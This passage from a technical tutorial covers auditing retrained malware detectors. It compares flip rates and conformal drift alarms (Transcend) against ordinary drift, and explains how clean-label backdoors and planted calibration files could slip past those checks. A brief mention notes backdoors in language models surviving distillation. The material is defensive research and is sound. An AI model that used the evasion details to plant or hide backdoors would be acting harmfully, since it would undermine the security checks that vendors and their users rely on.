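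Haque and colleagues nevertheless count Airpush among the stable families, because the similarity between each year's files and the previous year's stayed about the same. A family that changes by the same amount every year would pass that test and could still end up far from where it began. Whether a family counts as having drifted can therefore depend on the measure, so an auditor should compare each family's current files with last month's and with those on which the detector first learned the family.

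Month 31 of the test period falls at about the start of 2017, when the frozen Drebin's quarterly score also fell to 0.31 and the LAMDA classifiers got much worse. All three results draw on AndroZoo, a research collection of Android apps, so they may reflect one event in that collection and shouldn't count as three confirmations. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the collected files representing the real mix and on correct family labels for every month.

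### Labels that change later

Versions also differ because antivirus verdicts are revised, which can take a long time. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 partly because of a finding by Miller and colleagues that VirusTotal verdicts take about a year to settle. If that finding is right, Joyce and colleagues, who waited 30 days before labelling, probably missed some of the corrections.

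A vendor that retrains monthly can't wait a year. When it trains version 8, it has the new month's files and, if it refreshes its labels, newer verdicts on the old files. Some of the difference between versions 7 and 8 then comes from corrected labels on old files. To separate this effect from that of the new files, the vendor can first retrain version 7 on exactly the same files with today's labels, then add the new batch. Suppose the weight of PayService falls from 0.40 to 0.35 in the first step and to −0.10 in the second. Corrected labels then account for 0.05 of the fall and the new batch for 0.45. The split can differ slightly if the vendor adds the batch before correcting the labels, so it is worth trying both orders.

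Label errors alone can change a detector substantially. In the DroidEvolver experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues updated the same detector on the same 2015 and 2016 apps, once with its own verdicts as labels and once with correct labels. F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with the detector's own verdicts and above 0.8 with correct labels, and the difference appeared in the first month of testing. Antivirus labels should do less damage than a detector's own verdicts, but an auditor who ignores them may blame new files for a change caused by a revised antivirus verdict.

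### Replaying past retraining cycles

Because ordinary change has so many sources, the best baseline is the vendor's own retraining history, which the auditor can replay. For each past retraining cycle, the auditor restores the files and labels the vendor had at the time, trains the versions before and after with the same code, and tests both on the following month's files, as the *TESSERACT* constraints require. For each pair, the auditor then records the same statistics that look odd in the new release, such as the largest change in any weight, the negative flip rate, or the share of new files that a drift detector rejects.

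The table below shows an invented replay for the vendor's detector. For each update, the last column gives the number of newly missed files from the family with the most of them. The test sets are all the same size.

| Update | Largest change in a weight | Newly missed files, worst family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.22 | 9 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.31 | 14 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.58 | 41 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.18 | 6 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.27 | 12 |
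| 6 to 7 | 0.35 | 17 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.50 | 60 |

A simple way to judge the newest value is by its rank. If n past updates are available and m of them had a value at least as large, let p = (1 + m) / (n + 1). When the new update is of the same kind as the old ones, every rank is equally likely, so a small p is unusual. For the weights, one past update had a larger change, so p = 2/7, or about 0.29, which is unremarkable. For the missed files, no past update was as bad, so p = 1/7, or about 0.14.

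The replay must use the labels the vendor had at the time. If the auditor uses today's labels, the old cycles benefit from months of corrections that the newest cycle hasn't had, and the newest one will look worse than it is. Each test month also needs enough files. Pendlebury and colleagues use a rule of thumb of at least 1,000. Because training a neural network involves random choices, the auditor should train each version several times to see how much the results differ when the data are identical.

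The method's most obvious weakness is that vendors have few past updates. With six, p cannot fall below 1/7, however extreme the new value is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 past updates, and reaching 0.01 takes 99, which is more than eight years of monthly releases. An auditor who records 20 statistics over seven updates should also expect about three to be at their highest in the newest update even if nothing is wrong. The auditor should therefore choose a few statistics before looking at version 8. Public collections such as LAMDA cover many more months, but their files come from different sources and in different proportions than the vendor's, so they show what natural drift can look like but not what is normal for this vendor.

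Ranking also assumes that the future resembles the past, and new families regularly break this assumption. A replay that ended in late 2016 would have contained nothing like Dnotua, and the first update trained on that family would have looked extreme on almost any statistic. An alarm would have correctly flagged an unusual update, but treating the alarm as a sign of an attack would have been a mistake. The auditor could limit the comparison for version 8 to past updates in which a new family arrived, but that leaves even fewer cycles.

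Finally, someone may have poisoned the history itself. Suppose the update from version 3 to version 4, with its weight change of 0.58, was an earlier attack that nobody noticed. Without it, the new change of 0.50 would be the largest on record instead of looking ordinary. A "boiling frog" attack has a similar effect, because the replay records its small, steady changes as normal. The auditor can reduce this risk by investigating the most extreme past updates before comparing the new one with them. Old files are easier to investigate than new ones, since analysts have had time to name their families and the antivirus verdicts have mostly settled. But settled verdicts can't expose a clean-label attack, so the auditor may still be unable to tell whether poisoning or drift caused an old change.

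## What does testing the old and the new model on the same files reveal?

The auditor found the 60 missed apps by running versions 7 and 8 on the same files. Software engineers call this a regression test. They rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything that worked before has broken. To test a malware detector this way, the vendor keeps a set of labelled files, runs the old and new versions on each one, and compares their verdicts.

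### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is a file that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) for image classifiers. For N test files x_i with true labels y_i,

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[f_old(x_i) = y_i and f_new(x_i) ≠ y_i],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positive flip rate (PFR) is the share of files that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right.

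The new version's accuracy is the old version's accuracy minus the NFR plus the PFR. In continual learning, which studies models that learn from successive batches of data, forgetting means a loss of accuracy on earlier data. It equals NFR − PFR if the previous version was the best so far on those data. Suppose version 7 is the best so far and catches 8,400 of 10,000 malware files. Version 8 misses 317 of those but catches 350 that version 7 missed, so it catches 8,433. Accuracy has improved and forgetting is slightly negative, yet 317 malicious files that version 7 caught now get through.

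Some flips come from chance alone. Yan and colleagues compared two large image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Each was right on 78.3% of the test pictures, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of them, which implies a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 5% if the flips split evenly. Starting from the old version's weights didn't prevent negative flips. A malware detector has only two possible verdicts, so every disagreement between two versions is either a positive or a negative flip.

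### How many flips to expect without an attack

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ordinary updates make a detector miss malware it used to catch. It used two collections of Android apps. The first, ELSA, has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware. Its malware includes only apps that at least ten antivirus engines flagged and that a labelling tool assigned to a single family (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024, *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*). The second follows the *TESSERACT* rules and has about 237,000 apps from 2014 to 2018.

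Ghiani and colleagues divided each collection into three-month windows. They trained on 80% of each window, kept 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. The detector was a small neural network that used Drebin's yes/no features, and they fixed the list of features after the first window. New component names therefore never entered the detector, and all the flips came from changes in how the detector used old features.

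They compared several ways to update the detector at each new window. Plain updating continues training the previous version on the new window alone. The cumulative method trains on the new window and all earlier ones, which becomes expensive as files accumulate. They also tested five continual-learning methods:

- Replay stores 200 old files and mixes them into the new training data.
- A-GEM also stores 200 old files, and uses them to avoid training steps that would make the detector worse on old data.
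- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence estimate which weights mattered for earlier windows and penalise changes to them.
- Learning without Forgetting penalises the new version for giving different outputs from the old one.

They calculated the NFR in two ways. Let NFR_j^k be the rate on test files from window j when version k replaces version k − 1. The backward form averages NFR_j^k over windows 1 to k, which hold past and current files. The forward form averages it over windows k to the last window, K, which hold current and future files. Suppose version 3 of a detector has an NFR of 4%, 3%, 1% and 2% on four successive windows. Its backward NFR is (4 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.7%, and its forward NFR is (1 + 2)/2, or 1.5%. A vendor can calculate the backward form on release day from its archive, but must collect later files to calculate the forward form.

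The table gives backward results for malware. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches.

| Update method | ELSA: recall | ELSA: malware NFR | TESSERACT: recall | TESSERACT: malware NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New window only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| Replay of 200 old files | 83.2% | 2.76% | 85.7% | 2.28% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 84.5% | 1.48% | 84.6% | 1.87% |
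| All files so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

EWC, synaptic intelligence and A-GEM are designed to prevent forgetting, but on ELSA they did no better than plain updating, with negative flip rates (NFRs) of about 3.4% on malware. The NFR for harmless apps was much lower, at 0.48% with plain updating. But harmless apps outnumber malware nine to one in ELSA, so an update would produce about 43 new false alarms and about 32 newly missed malicious apps per 10,000 apps.

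Training on all files has an advantage partly because a more accurate detector makes fewer errors, and each negative flip is an error. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the NFR by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, (1 − E_old) × E_new, where E is the error rate. A rough calculation from the average recall on ELSA gives 3.17 / 13.4, or about 24%, for plain updating and 1.16 / 11.3, or about 10%, for training on all files. Training on all files therefore makes versions more consistent as well as more accurate.

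Other detectors had a higher malware NFR than the small network. A linear classifier on the same ELSA features had a rate of 6.13% with plain updating and 2.38% with all past files. A larger neural network that reads the app's instructions directly had rates of 7.08% and 2.91%. The small network's malware NFR on ELSA was 3.08% on future files with plain updating, about the same as on past files. Ghiani and colleagues also tested detectors that identify the malware family, adding ten families at a time until there were 100. The average NFR of these detectors ranged from 1.5% with all past files to 18.9% with A-GEM.

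Even without an attacker, the malware NFR of the ordinary detectors in these experiments ranged from 0.54% to 7.08%, a factor of 13. The vendor's own replayed updates are therefore a safer baseline than any published figure, provided that the replay uses the vendor's real update method. The published rates also rest on few files. Each ELSA window has 1,250 test apps, about 125 of them malware, so an NFR of 3.17% is about four malicious apps per window. That is enough to estimate an average over many windows and runs, but too few to measure how often the new model stops detecting a whole family.

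### Training the new version to agree with the old one

Vendors can reduce negative flips during training. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues introduced and Ghiani and colleagues applied to malware, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L:

Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ · Σ (α + β · 1[f_old(x_i) = y_i]) · ½‖f(x_i) − f_old(x_i)‖².

The last factor grows as the new version's raw output for a file moves further from the old version's. The weight is α for every training file, plus β if the old version classified it correctly. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. With β = 0, the method is ordinary distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs.

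Ghiani and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.5. If the score is treated as a single output, and the old version gives a file 2.0 and the new one gives it 1.0, half the squared difference is 0.5. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is then 0.75 if the old version was right and 0.5 if it was wrong. The method therefore also discourages the new version from correcting old mistakes, although less strongly. Dropping α, so that the penalty applies only where the old version was right, isn't a good solution. When Yan and colleagues did this with pictures, the NFR fell only from 6.44% to 5.25%. With α = 1 and β = 5 it fell to 2.35%, while the new classifier's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

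On ELSA, the method cut the negative flip rate (NFR) on malware from 3.17% to 1.05%, lower than the rate from training on all past files. Recall fell only from 84.0% to 83.7%, and F1 rose from 84.5% to 86.5% because there were fewer false alarms. Recall fell more elsewhere. On the TESSERACT apps, the NFR fell from 2.92% to 1.75% and recall from 84.9% to 81.3%. On future TESSERACT files, recall dropped from 70.8% to 61.9%. The larger network's NFR fell from 7.08% to 3.35%, but its recall dropped from 76.3% to 63.9%. For every 10,000 malicious apps, the larger network therefore had about 370 fewer negative flips at each update but missed about 1,240 more apps overall, which looks like a bad trade for most vendors.

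Ghiani and colleagues consider the method most useful where missing a previously blocked threat is costly, and less useful where malware quickly goes out of date. The method also affects the audit, because a vendor that uses it should expect fewer flips when nothing is wrong.

### Counting flips by family

If the vendor keeps an archive of 10,000 malware files and uses plain updating, with the same NFR as in the ELSA experiment, the auditor should expect about 317 negative flips. Ghiani and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points across five runs, or 156 files in this archive. This is only a rough guide to how much the vendor's own updates would differ from one another.

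If the update also makes the detector miss 30 of the 40 files in one small family, the total rises to about 347 flips, which is well within the usual variation. With positive-congruent training, the auditor would expect about 105 flips with a standard deviation of 36, so 30 more would still be unremarkable. But if flips were spread evenly, a family of 40 files would have only one or two, so 30 would be obvious to anyone who counts flips separately for each family.

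It is harder to decide how surprising the loss is, because files in one family tend to flip together, as the 60 missed apps did. Assuming that each file flips independently with a probability of 3.17% would wrongly put the chance of losing 30 or more out of 40 below 1 in 10³⁵. The auditor should instead compare the loss with the worst family's loss in each past update, as in the replay in the previous section.

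Small families make this comparison noisy. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied backdoors using 14,775 malicious Android apps from 400 families. The 13 largest families made up 80% of the files, so the other 387 had fewer than eight files each on average. A family of four that loses three files has the same loss rate as a family of 40 that loses 30, and with hundreds of small families, some will lose that many by chance. The auditor can require both a high loss rate and a minimum number of lost files, but then the test can miss the loss of a whole family if it is very small. The test also excludes malware without a family name. ELSA left such malware out, and a vendor's archive would contain plenty of it.

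An update without poisoned data can also make a detector stop recognising a malware family. *MADAR* (2025) reports that when a detector was trained each month only on new files from EMBER, the Windows collection, it became progressively worse at recognising some of the most common malware families, as well as harmless programs and malware without a family name. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it probably happens because nothing in training maintains the detector's ability to recognise families that have stopped appearing among new files. *MADAR* also describes how criminals could exploit this by reintroducing old malware that the detector no longer recognises. They would not have to plant anything in the training data.

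An auditor can check for forgetting by looking at the training files. If the vendor trained only on the latest batches and they contained no files from the lost family, forgetting is the natural first guess. If the batches contained many correctly labelled files from the family and the detector still stopped detecting it, something else must have outweighed them. The payment example showed that this could be either a planted batch or ordinary new apps. The flip test identifies the files whose changed verdicts need explaining, but the auditor has to find the cause by other means, such as counterfactual retraining.

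### Files that aren't in the archive

Flip tests miss any backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test files, however many files are tested. If the weight of PayService is the only one that changed between versions 7 and 8, a file without PayService gets the same score from both. An archive of malware from before the family adopted the payment library would then give an NFR of zero, for the family and overall. The auditor found the 60 missed apps only because recent malware already contained PayService.

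An update can also make a model worse on modified files without any poisoning. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers on pictures with small changes chosen to cause errors. The new model misclassified altered versions of some pictures that the old model had classified correctly under every change tried, even when the new model was more robust on average. It typically got very few of these pictures wrong in their unaltered form, so a test on unaltered pictures would have missed almost all of the failures. If malware detectors behave the same way, an auditor who adds modified files to the archive will find new failures after ordinary updates, and will need a separate baseline for them.

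Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that Yang and colleagues designed to study how well a backdoor can hide, is especially hard for regression tests to catch. Earlier backdoors for malware detectors let through any malware that carried the trigger. Yang and colleagues reasoned that criminals have little interest in protecting other people's malware, so their backdoor is meant to work only when the trigger appears together with the features that one family's files already share. The attack is clean-label, and in the main experiments the planted files were harmless apps making up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 files.

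They tested it on ten Android families. Among malicious apps that a clean detector would have caught, the backdoored detector missed 74% to 98% of the chosen family's apps when they carried the trigger, and 9% to 66% of other malware with the same trigger. For Mobisec, a family of 48 files, the rates were 98% and 23%. This limits another possible test, in which the auditor adds a suspected trigger to malware from other families, because the backdoored detector might still catch most of that malware.

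On files without the trigger, the backdoored detectors had F1 scores of 0.923 to 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean one, so a release test based on F1 would not detect the backdoor. But this score covers all families together, so it is weak evidence about the protected family. A third of the data was for testing, so the test set held about 16 Mobisec files among some 4,900 malicious ones. If the backdoor had made the detector miss all 16 without any trigger, recall would have fallen by about 0.3 points and F1 would barely have changed. The backdoor is designed not to affect these files without the trigger, but if it does affect some, a family-level flip test is the most likely to show it.

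Having many older files from the family is of limited help. In three of the families, Yang and colleagues put about two thirds of the untriggered files into the training set, correctly labelled as malware. The attack still succeeded on at least 88% of the triggered files.

Specialised backdoor detectors didn't reliably detect Jigsaw Puzzle either. One of them, MNTD, trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and learns to distinguish the two kinds. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor in the same Android detector but at most 0.56 against Jigsaw Puzzle. Three other methods also failed.

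Yang and colleagues suggest that defenders could search for a backdoor one family at a time, but an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups or by protecting only new variants, which by definition aren't in the vendor's archive. Yang and colleagues split apps from 2015 and 2016 at random to keep software evolution out of their results, so their experiments don't show how long such a backdoor would last in a detector that the vendor retrains every month.

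### When the old version already has a backdoor

A file counts as a negative flip only if the old version classified it correctly. If an attacker planted a backdoor before version 7, then versions 7 and 8 both miss the triggered malware, and comparing them shows no flips even if the test set contains the trigger. Comparing only consecutive versions can also hide slow losses. If each of six updates causes the detector to miss five more files from a family of 40, no single update shows a large loss, but the detector ends up missing 30 files. The auditor should therefore compare version 8 with several older versions as well as with version 7, and record for each file whether any of them caught it. The usual definition of forgetting similarly compares the new version's average score with that of the best earlier version.

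Training for consistency might make an inherited backdoor last longer. Positive-congruent training rewards the new version for copying the old one's outputs. In a clean-label attack, the old version classified the planted harmless files correctly, so they get the full weight α + β if they are still in the training data. This is an inference from the formula. Ghiani and colleagues assumed clean labels and did not study backdoors, and the closest experiments used images or language models.

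Most of those experiments suggest that ordinary backdoors fade. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022), Li, Bhagoji and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers, usually by poisoning 10% of one batch, and then updated the classifiers on clean pictures that drifted a little each time. The backdoors gradually stopped working, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed about the same. Larger training steps (higher learning rates) removed the backdoors faster, and continued poisoning made them last longer. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that three known backdoors did not survive updates with Learning without Forgetting, which, like positive-congruent training, ties the new model to the old one's outputs. This is probably the best available evidence against the worry about positive-congruent training. But the same paper also proposes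 a backdoor designed to persist, and *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) found that an attacker can exploit EWC to make a model retain planted misinformation.

Whether a backdoor survives distillation seems to depend heavily on the type of trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, note that distillation on clean data typically removes artificial triggers, because they never occur in the data. Their own backdoor uses patterns that are common in ordinary pictures, and it still worked more than 96% of the time after such distillation. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found the same contrast in language models. Earlier backdoors mostly failed to pass through distillation, but one with a trigger made of common pieces of text did pass.

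PayService resembles these common patterns more than an artificial one. If real shops use the payment library, each new batch contains harmless apps with it, and both the labels and the penalty for disagreeing with the old version tend to keep the library's weight low. Li and colleagues' backdoors faded because later batches contained no planted files, but a vendor that retrains on everything it has ever collected would put the 500 apps back into training every month. Retraining on everything had the highest recall in Ghiani and colleagues' experiments.

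## What does a Transcend alarm say about a file?

Regression tests need labelled files, and they find a backdoor only if some of those files contain its trigger. A drift detector can work earlier, because it scores each new file before anyone has labelled it. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the best-known drift detectors for malware. It is meant to warn a vendor that a classifier is ageing before its accuracy drops.

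Transcend measures how well each of the classifier's verdicts is supported by files the vendor already knows, without changing the verdicts. An alarm means the verdict has too little support to rely on, and the vendor can then quarantine the file until an analyst has looked at it.

### One file, step by step

The method starts from a nonconformity measure, a function whose value is higher the less a file resembles a group of known files. Most classifiers provide one. Barbero and colleagues suggest, among others, the distance from the average file of a class, or the share of trees in a random forest whose prediction differs from the forest's. For a linear classifier like Drebin, they use the distance from the boundary between the classes, so an app on the benign side fits the benign class less well the closer it is to the boundary.

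Suppose a shop app reaches the vendor while version 7 is in use. The app uses telephony, Wi-Fi and PayService, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. The score is below the threshold of 1.0, so version 7 labels the app benign. Its nonconformity is f(x) − t = −0.2 with the benign class and t − f(x) = 0.2 with the malware class. The vendor also has 200 benign and 200 malicious calibration files, which have known labels and were not used in training.

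The conformal p-value for a class is the share of its calibration files that fit the class no better than the new file:

p = |{α in S : α ≥ α_new}| / |S|,

where S contains the nonconformity scores of the class's calibration files and α_new is the score of the new file. Six of the 200 benign files score 0.8 or more, so the benign p-value is 6/200, or 0.03. Two of the 200 malicious files score 0.8 or less, so the malware p-value is 0.01.

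Credibility is the p-value of the class that the classifier predicted, here 0.03. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes, here 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. These values mean that the app fits the benign class poorly and the malicious class even worse. The 0.99 does not mean that the app has a 99% chance of being benign. High credibility with low confidence would mean that the app fits both classes well.

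A classifier's own probabilities don't show when a file resembles neither class. They have to add up to 1, so even such a file gets at least 0.5 for one of the two classes. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, Jordaney (2019) trained a classifier to sort Windows malware into families, leaving out the 751 files of one family, Tracur. When he tested it on those files, their p-values were close to zero for every known family, but some of their probabilities were above 0.5.

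Finally, Transcend applies a separate threshold to each class. If the threshold for benign verdicts is 0.05, Transcend rejects the verdict on the shop app. Barbero and colleagues choose the thresholds by trying many combinations on calibration files. Among the combinations that reject fewer than 15% of files, they keep the one with the best F1 on the accepted files.

Some alarms will occur even if software hasn't changed. If a new benign app comes from the same distribution as the 200 benign calibration apps, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when they are all ranked by fit. Its p-value falls below 0.05 when at most nine of the 200 fit as badly or worse. The chance of that is 10/201, or about 5%, so in a month with 9,000 new benign apps, about 450 would raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. One alarm is therefore very weak evidence of change, and the auditor should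 look at how many there are.

### Transcend and Transcendent

In the first Android experiment, Jordaney et al. trained Drebin's classifier on about 129,000 apps from 2010 to 2012. They tested it on 9,000 apps, half of them malware, from Marvin, a collection that runs to 2014. The classifier caught only 1,610 of the 4,500 malicious apps, or 36%. Transcend rejected 2,386 of the 2,890 malicious apps the classifier missed, and recall on the remaining apps rose to 76%.

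The classifier flagged the same 1,610 apps as before, so it caught no more malware. Recall rose because the rejected apps no longer counted. Transcend had rejected most of the malware that the classifier missed, which is valuable only if analysts then examine those apps. It also rejected 241 benign apps that the classifier had labeled correctly. Jordaney then retrained the classifier with the rejected apps under their correct labels. The retrained classifier caught 94% of the malware in a fresh batch from Marvin, but it also flagged 87 of 4,500 benign apps, up from 2 of 4,500 in the first test.

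Barbero and colleagues objected that joining two collections had made the drift artificially easy to detect. The divergence between malware features in the training and test files was 697 in the original data, compared with an average of 190 in their own, which came from a single repository. They evaluated their version of the method, Transcendent, on about 233,000 benign and 26,000 malicious Android apps. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested on each of the following 48 months, in line with the *TESSERACT* constraints.

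They also made calibration much cheaper. The original method removes one training file, retrains the classifier on the rest, computes the file's p-value, and repeats this for every file. At ten minutes per training run, they estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They tried three alternatives:

- An approximation of the original method leaves out a tenth of the files at a time instead of a single file.
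- The inductive evaluator sets aside one calibration set and trains once on the rest.
- The cross-conformal evaluator divides the files into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each of which uses a different part for calibration. It accepts a verdict if more than half of the ten accept it.

The table gives their F1 scores as area under time over the 48 months.

| Calibration | All files, no rejection | Accepted files, credibility only | Accepted files, credibility and confidence | Processor hours |
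|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth left out at a time | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 46 |
| One calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 12 |
| Ten-part vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.96 | about 36 |

Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities did far worse, scoring 0.39 to 0.53 on accepted files, and rejected many correct verdicts. The inductive evaluator's results depend on which files are in its one calibration set, and adding confidence seems to make up for some of the lost information. On a sample of Windows files small enough for the original method, all the alternatives performed about as well.

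For two of the three methods, F1 on the rejected files was zero in every month. This means only that the classifier would have caught none of the malware among those files, because F1 ignores benign files correctly labeled benign. Barbero and colleagues go too far in concluding that the classifier would have been wrong about every rejected file. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, or roughly 38,600 over the four years, but the whole dataset has only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps must have been benign. The classifier was probably right about most of these benign apps, as it was in Jordaney's experiment.

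Later studies have mostly used Transcendent as a starting point or a baseline. According to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), Kalný and colleagues compared their own drift detector with Transcendent on six malware families from EMBER2024. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) keeps the inductive evaluator but bases its nonconformity measure on the combined uncertainty of several neural networks, because a single network's uncertainty estimates may be poor under drift. The classifier's F1 in that study fell to 72% on a collection of packed malware. *DRMD* (2025) trains a detector by reinforcement learning, partly on Transcendent's Android data. With rejection, the detector improved on the baselines' area under time by an average of 14 points, but the gain varied a lot between settings.

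The most sceptical re-evaluation is *Aurora* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025). Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and Transcendent. The paper tests whether Android detectors that adapt to drift give their least trustworthy verdicts the lowest confidence, since rejection only helps if they do. With 50 newly labelled apps per update and a target of 400 rejections, rejecting files did not always raise F1, and for some methods it lowered F1 in some months. A detector can have well-calibrated probabilities and still fail this test. If it gives every file a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which files to reject. A vendor should therefore check on its own past files that rejected verdicts are wrong more often than accepted ones.

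### Why the alarm doesn't reveal the cause

The 5% false-alarm rate calculated above holds only if old and new files are exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't matter. Conformal prediction, the theory behind Transcend, also assumes that every new file belongs to a class seen in training. Barbero and colleagues argue that Transcend works because it treats very low credibility as a sign that one of these assumptions has failed. A rival method that relied on the assumptions to choose which verdicts to reject could hardly tell drifting Android apps from others, but did much better on a PDF dataset with little drift.

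Exchangeability fails under natural drift, and it also fails under poisoning because the attacker's files come from a different source than the calibration files. Suppose the 500 payment apps in the new batch all have the same three features as the shop app. Each then has a credibility of 0.03, and the month's alarms on benign apps rise from about 450 to about 920. The rise is a clear sign that something has changed, but 500 real shop apps with the same features would produce the same p-values, because Transcend calculates them only from feature vectors, the classifier, and labelled calibration files.

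Whether alarms increase on malware or on benign apps may be a clue to the cause. In Barbero and colleagues' data, Transcendent rejected a growing share of malware as the underlying classifier got worse, while the share of benign apps it rejected stayed fairly stable. A sudden increase in alarms on benign apps would therefore be unusual, and it could point to clean-label poisoning, which usually works through harmless files. The clue is weak because a popular new payment library or packer would have the same effect.

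An auditor could also test the whole sequence of files for exchangeability instead of each file separately. Jordaney discusses martingale tests, which work like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values will not be evenly spread between 0 and 1. For example, the gambler might multiply the stake by 0.5/√p after each file. A p-value of 0.25 then leaves the stake unchanged, while a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, so four in a row turn 1 into 39. If the files are exchangeable, and each p-value compares a file with all the earlier ones, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

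Jordaney objects that these tests need the true labels, which a vendor doesn't have when a file arrives. He also objects that they ignore how well a file fits the wrong class, which matters because criminals often design malware to look benign. The first objection hardly affects an auditor checking a training batch, since its files already have labels. Even so, a large stake would show only that the files were not exchangeable.

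### How planted files avoid an alarm

A planted file raises no alarm if it fits well within its class. For example, version 7 gives a nonconformity score of 0.5 to a shop app that uses Wi-Fi and PayService but not telephony. If 60 of the 200 benign calibration apps score at least 0.5, the shop app's credibility is 0.30, far above the threshold. Retraining on a set of such apps could still make the next version treat PayService as harmless. The nonconformity measure reduces the feature vector to a single distance, so it can't show that an otherwise ordinary file contains one unusual component.

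An auditor can learn a little more by plotting the p-values of a whole batch, which normally spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. If 500 near-identical apps all have a credibility of about 0.30, none of them raises an alarm, but the plot will show a spike. Honest developers who build their apps from the same template would also cause a spike.

It also helps to calculate the p-value for a training file's label instead of for the class the classifier predicts. A malicious file labelled benign will usually fit the benign class badly, so this should catch many mislabelled files. It doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, because a harmless app correctly labelled benign often fits that class well.

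Planted files can also escape notice by entering the calibration set. Suppose the vendor refreshes this set every month, and 20 of the payment apps with a score of 0.8 end up in it. The benign class now has 220 calibration files, and 26 of them fit no better than the next payment app. That app's credibility is 26/220, or about 0.12, whereas an identical app had a credibility of 0.03 before the refresh.

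If m of n calibration files fit no better than a new file, and k similar planted files join the calibration set, the p-value becomes (m + k)/(n + k). With m = 6 and n = 200, five planted files are enough to raise it above 0.05, to 11/205, or about 0.054. The vendor might choose new thresholds after the refresh, but those would also depend on the planted files. A naturally popular component becomes typical in the same way, but in that case the vendor wants the alarms to stop.

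Retraining can hide planted files even if the calibration set stays the same. Version 8 gives PayService a weight of −0.1, so the original shop app now scores 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3, well inside the benign class. If 90 of the 200 old benign files also score at least 0.3 under version 8, the app's credibility is 0.45. An auditor who uses the new version to check the files that trained it will probably find that they look ordinary, because training has adapted the version to them. Yang and colleagues' experiments on poisoned drift detectors suggest that how strongly this affects Transcendent in practice depends partly on the neural network it uses.

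### Scoring against a frozen reference

A vendor should therefore score incoming files against a reference that it froze before they arrived. The reference must include the classifier, its feature list, the calibration files and the thresholds, since a change to any of them can alter a p-value. For the version 8 batch, the vendor would use version 7 and a calibration set from before the month began. Before retraining, it would store every new file's p-values and source so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

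The calibration files should be separate from the files that trained the frozen classifier. A classifier usually fits its own training files better than new ones, so calibrating on them would make later files look strange and cause alarms unrelated to drift or poisoning. Jordaney's method avoids this by retraining without each file in turn, while the inductive evaluator sets calibration files aside before training.

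To judge the number of alarms, the auditor can include the rejection rate in the replay of past retraining cycles. The replay should score each old batch against the reference that existed just before it, because today's reference already reflects those batches.

A frozen reference becomes outdated. Transcendent's classifier never changed after 2014, and its rejection rate started near the 15% allowed in calibration and rose slowly every year. Barbero and colleagues regard this rise as a useful signal that the model needs retraining. They also chose thresholds to reject as few files as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or above on the calibration files. This kept rejections below 10% throughout, but F1 on the accepted files fell as drift increased. A vendor that froze its reference for years would therefore have to choose between examining more and more files and accepting worse verdicts.

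Replacing the reference every month reduces this problem but makes a "boiling frog" attack easier to miss. The vendor can score each batch against both last month's reference and a year-old one. If files score as ordinary against the recent reference but strange against the old one, the change built up gradually over the year. The auditor then has a dated list of files to trace to their sources. A real payment library that spread slowly through honest shops would also produce such a list. If the attack began more than a year ago, even the older reference contains planted files.

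## What does CADE add, and can its explanations point to a cause?

A Transcend score depends on the quality of its measure of fit, which usually comes from the classifier. Plain distances between feature vectors aren't a safe substitute, because they lose meaning when a file has thousands of features and most of them are zero. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a neural network to learn a distance from labelled files. It also lists the features that make a file unusual, which Transcend doesn't do. An auditor might hope such a list would show whether ordinary software change or an attacker made the file unusual.

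### A learned distance

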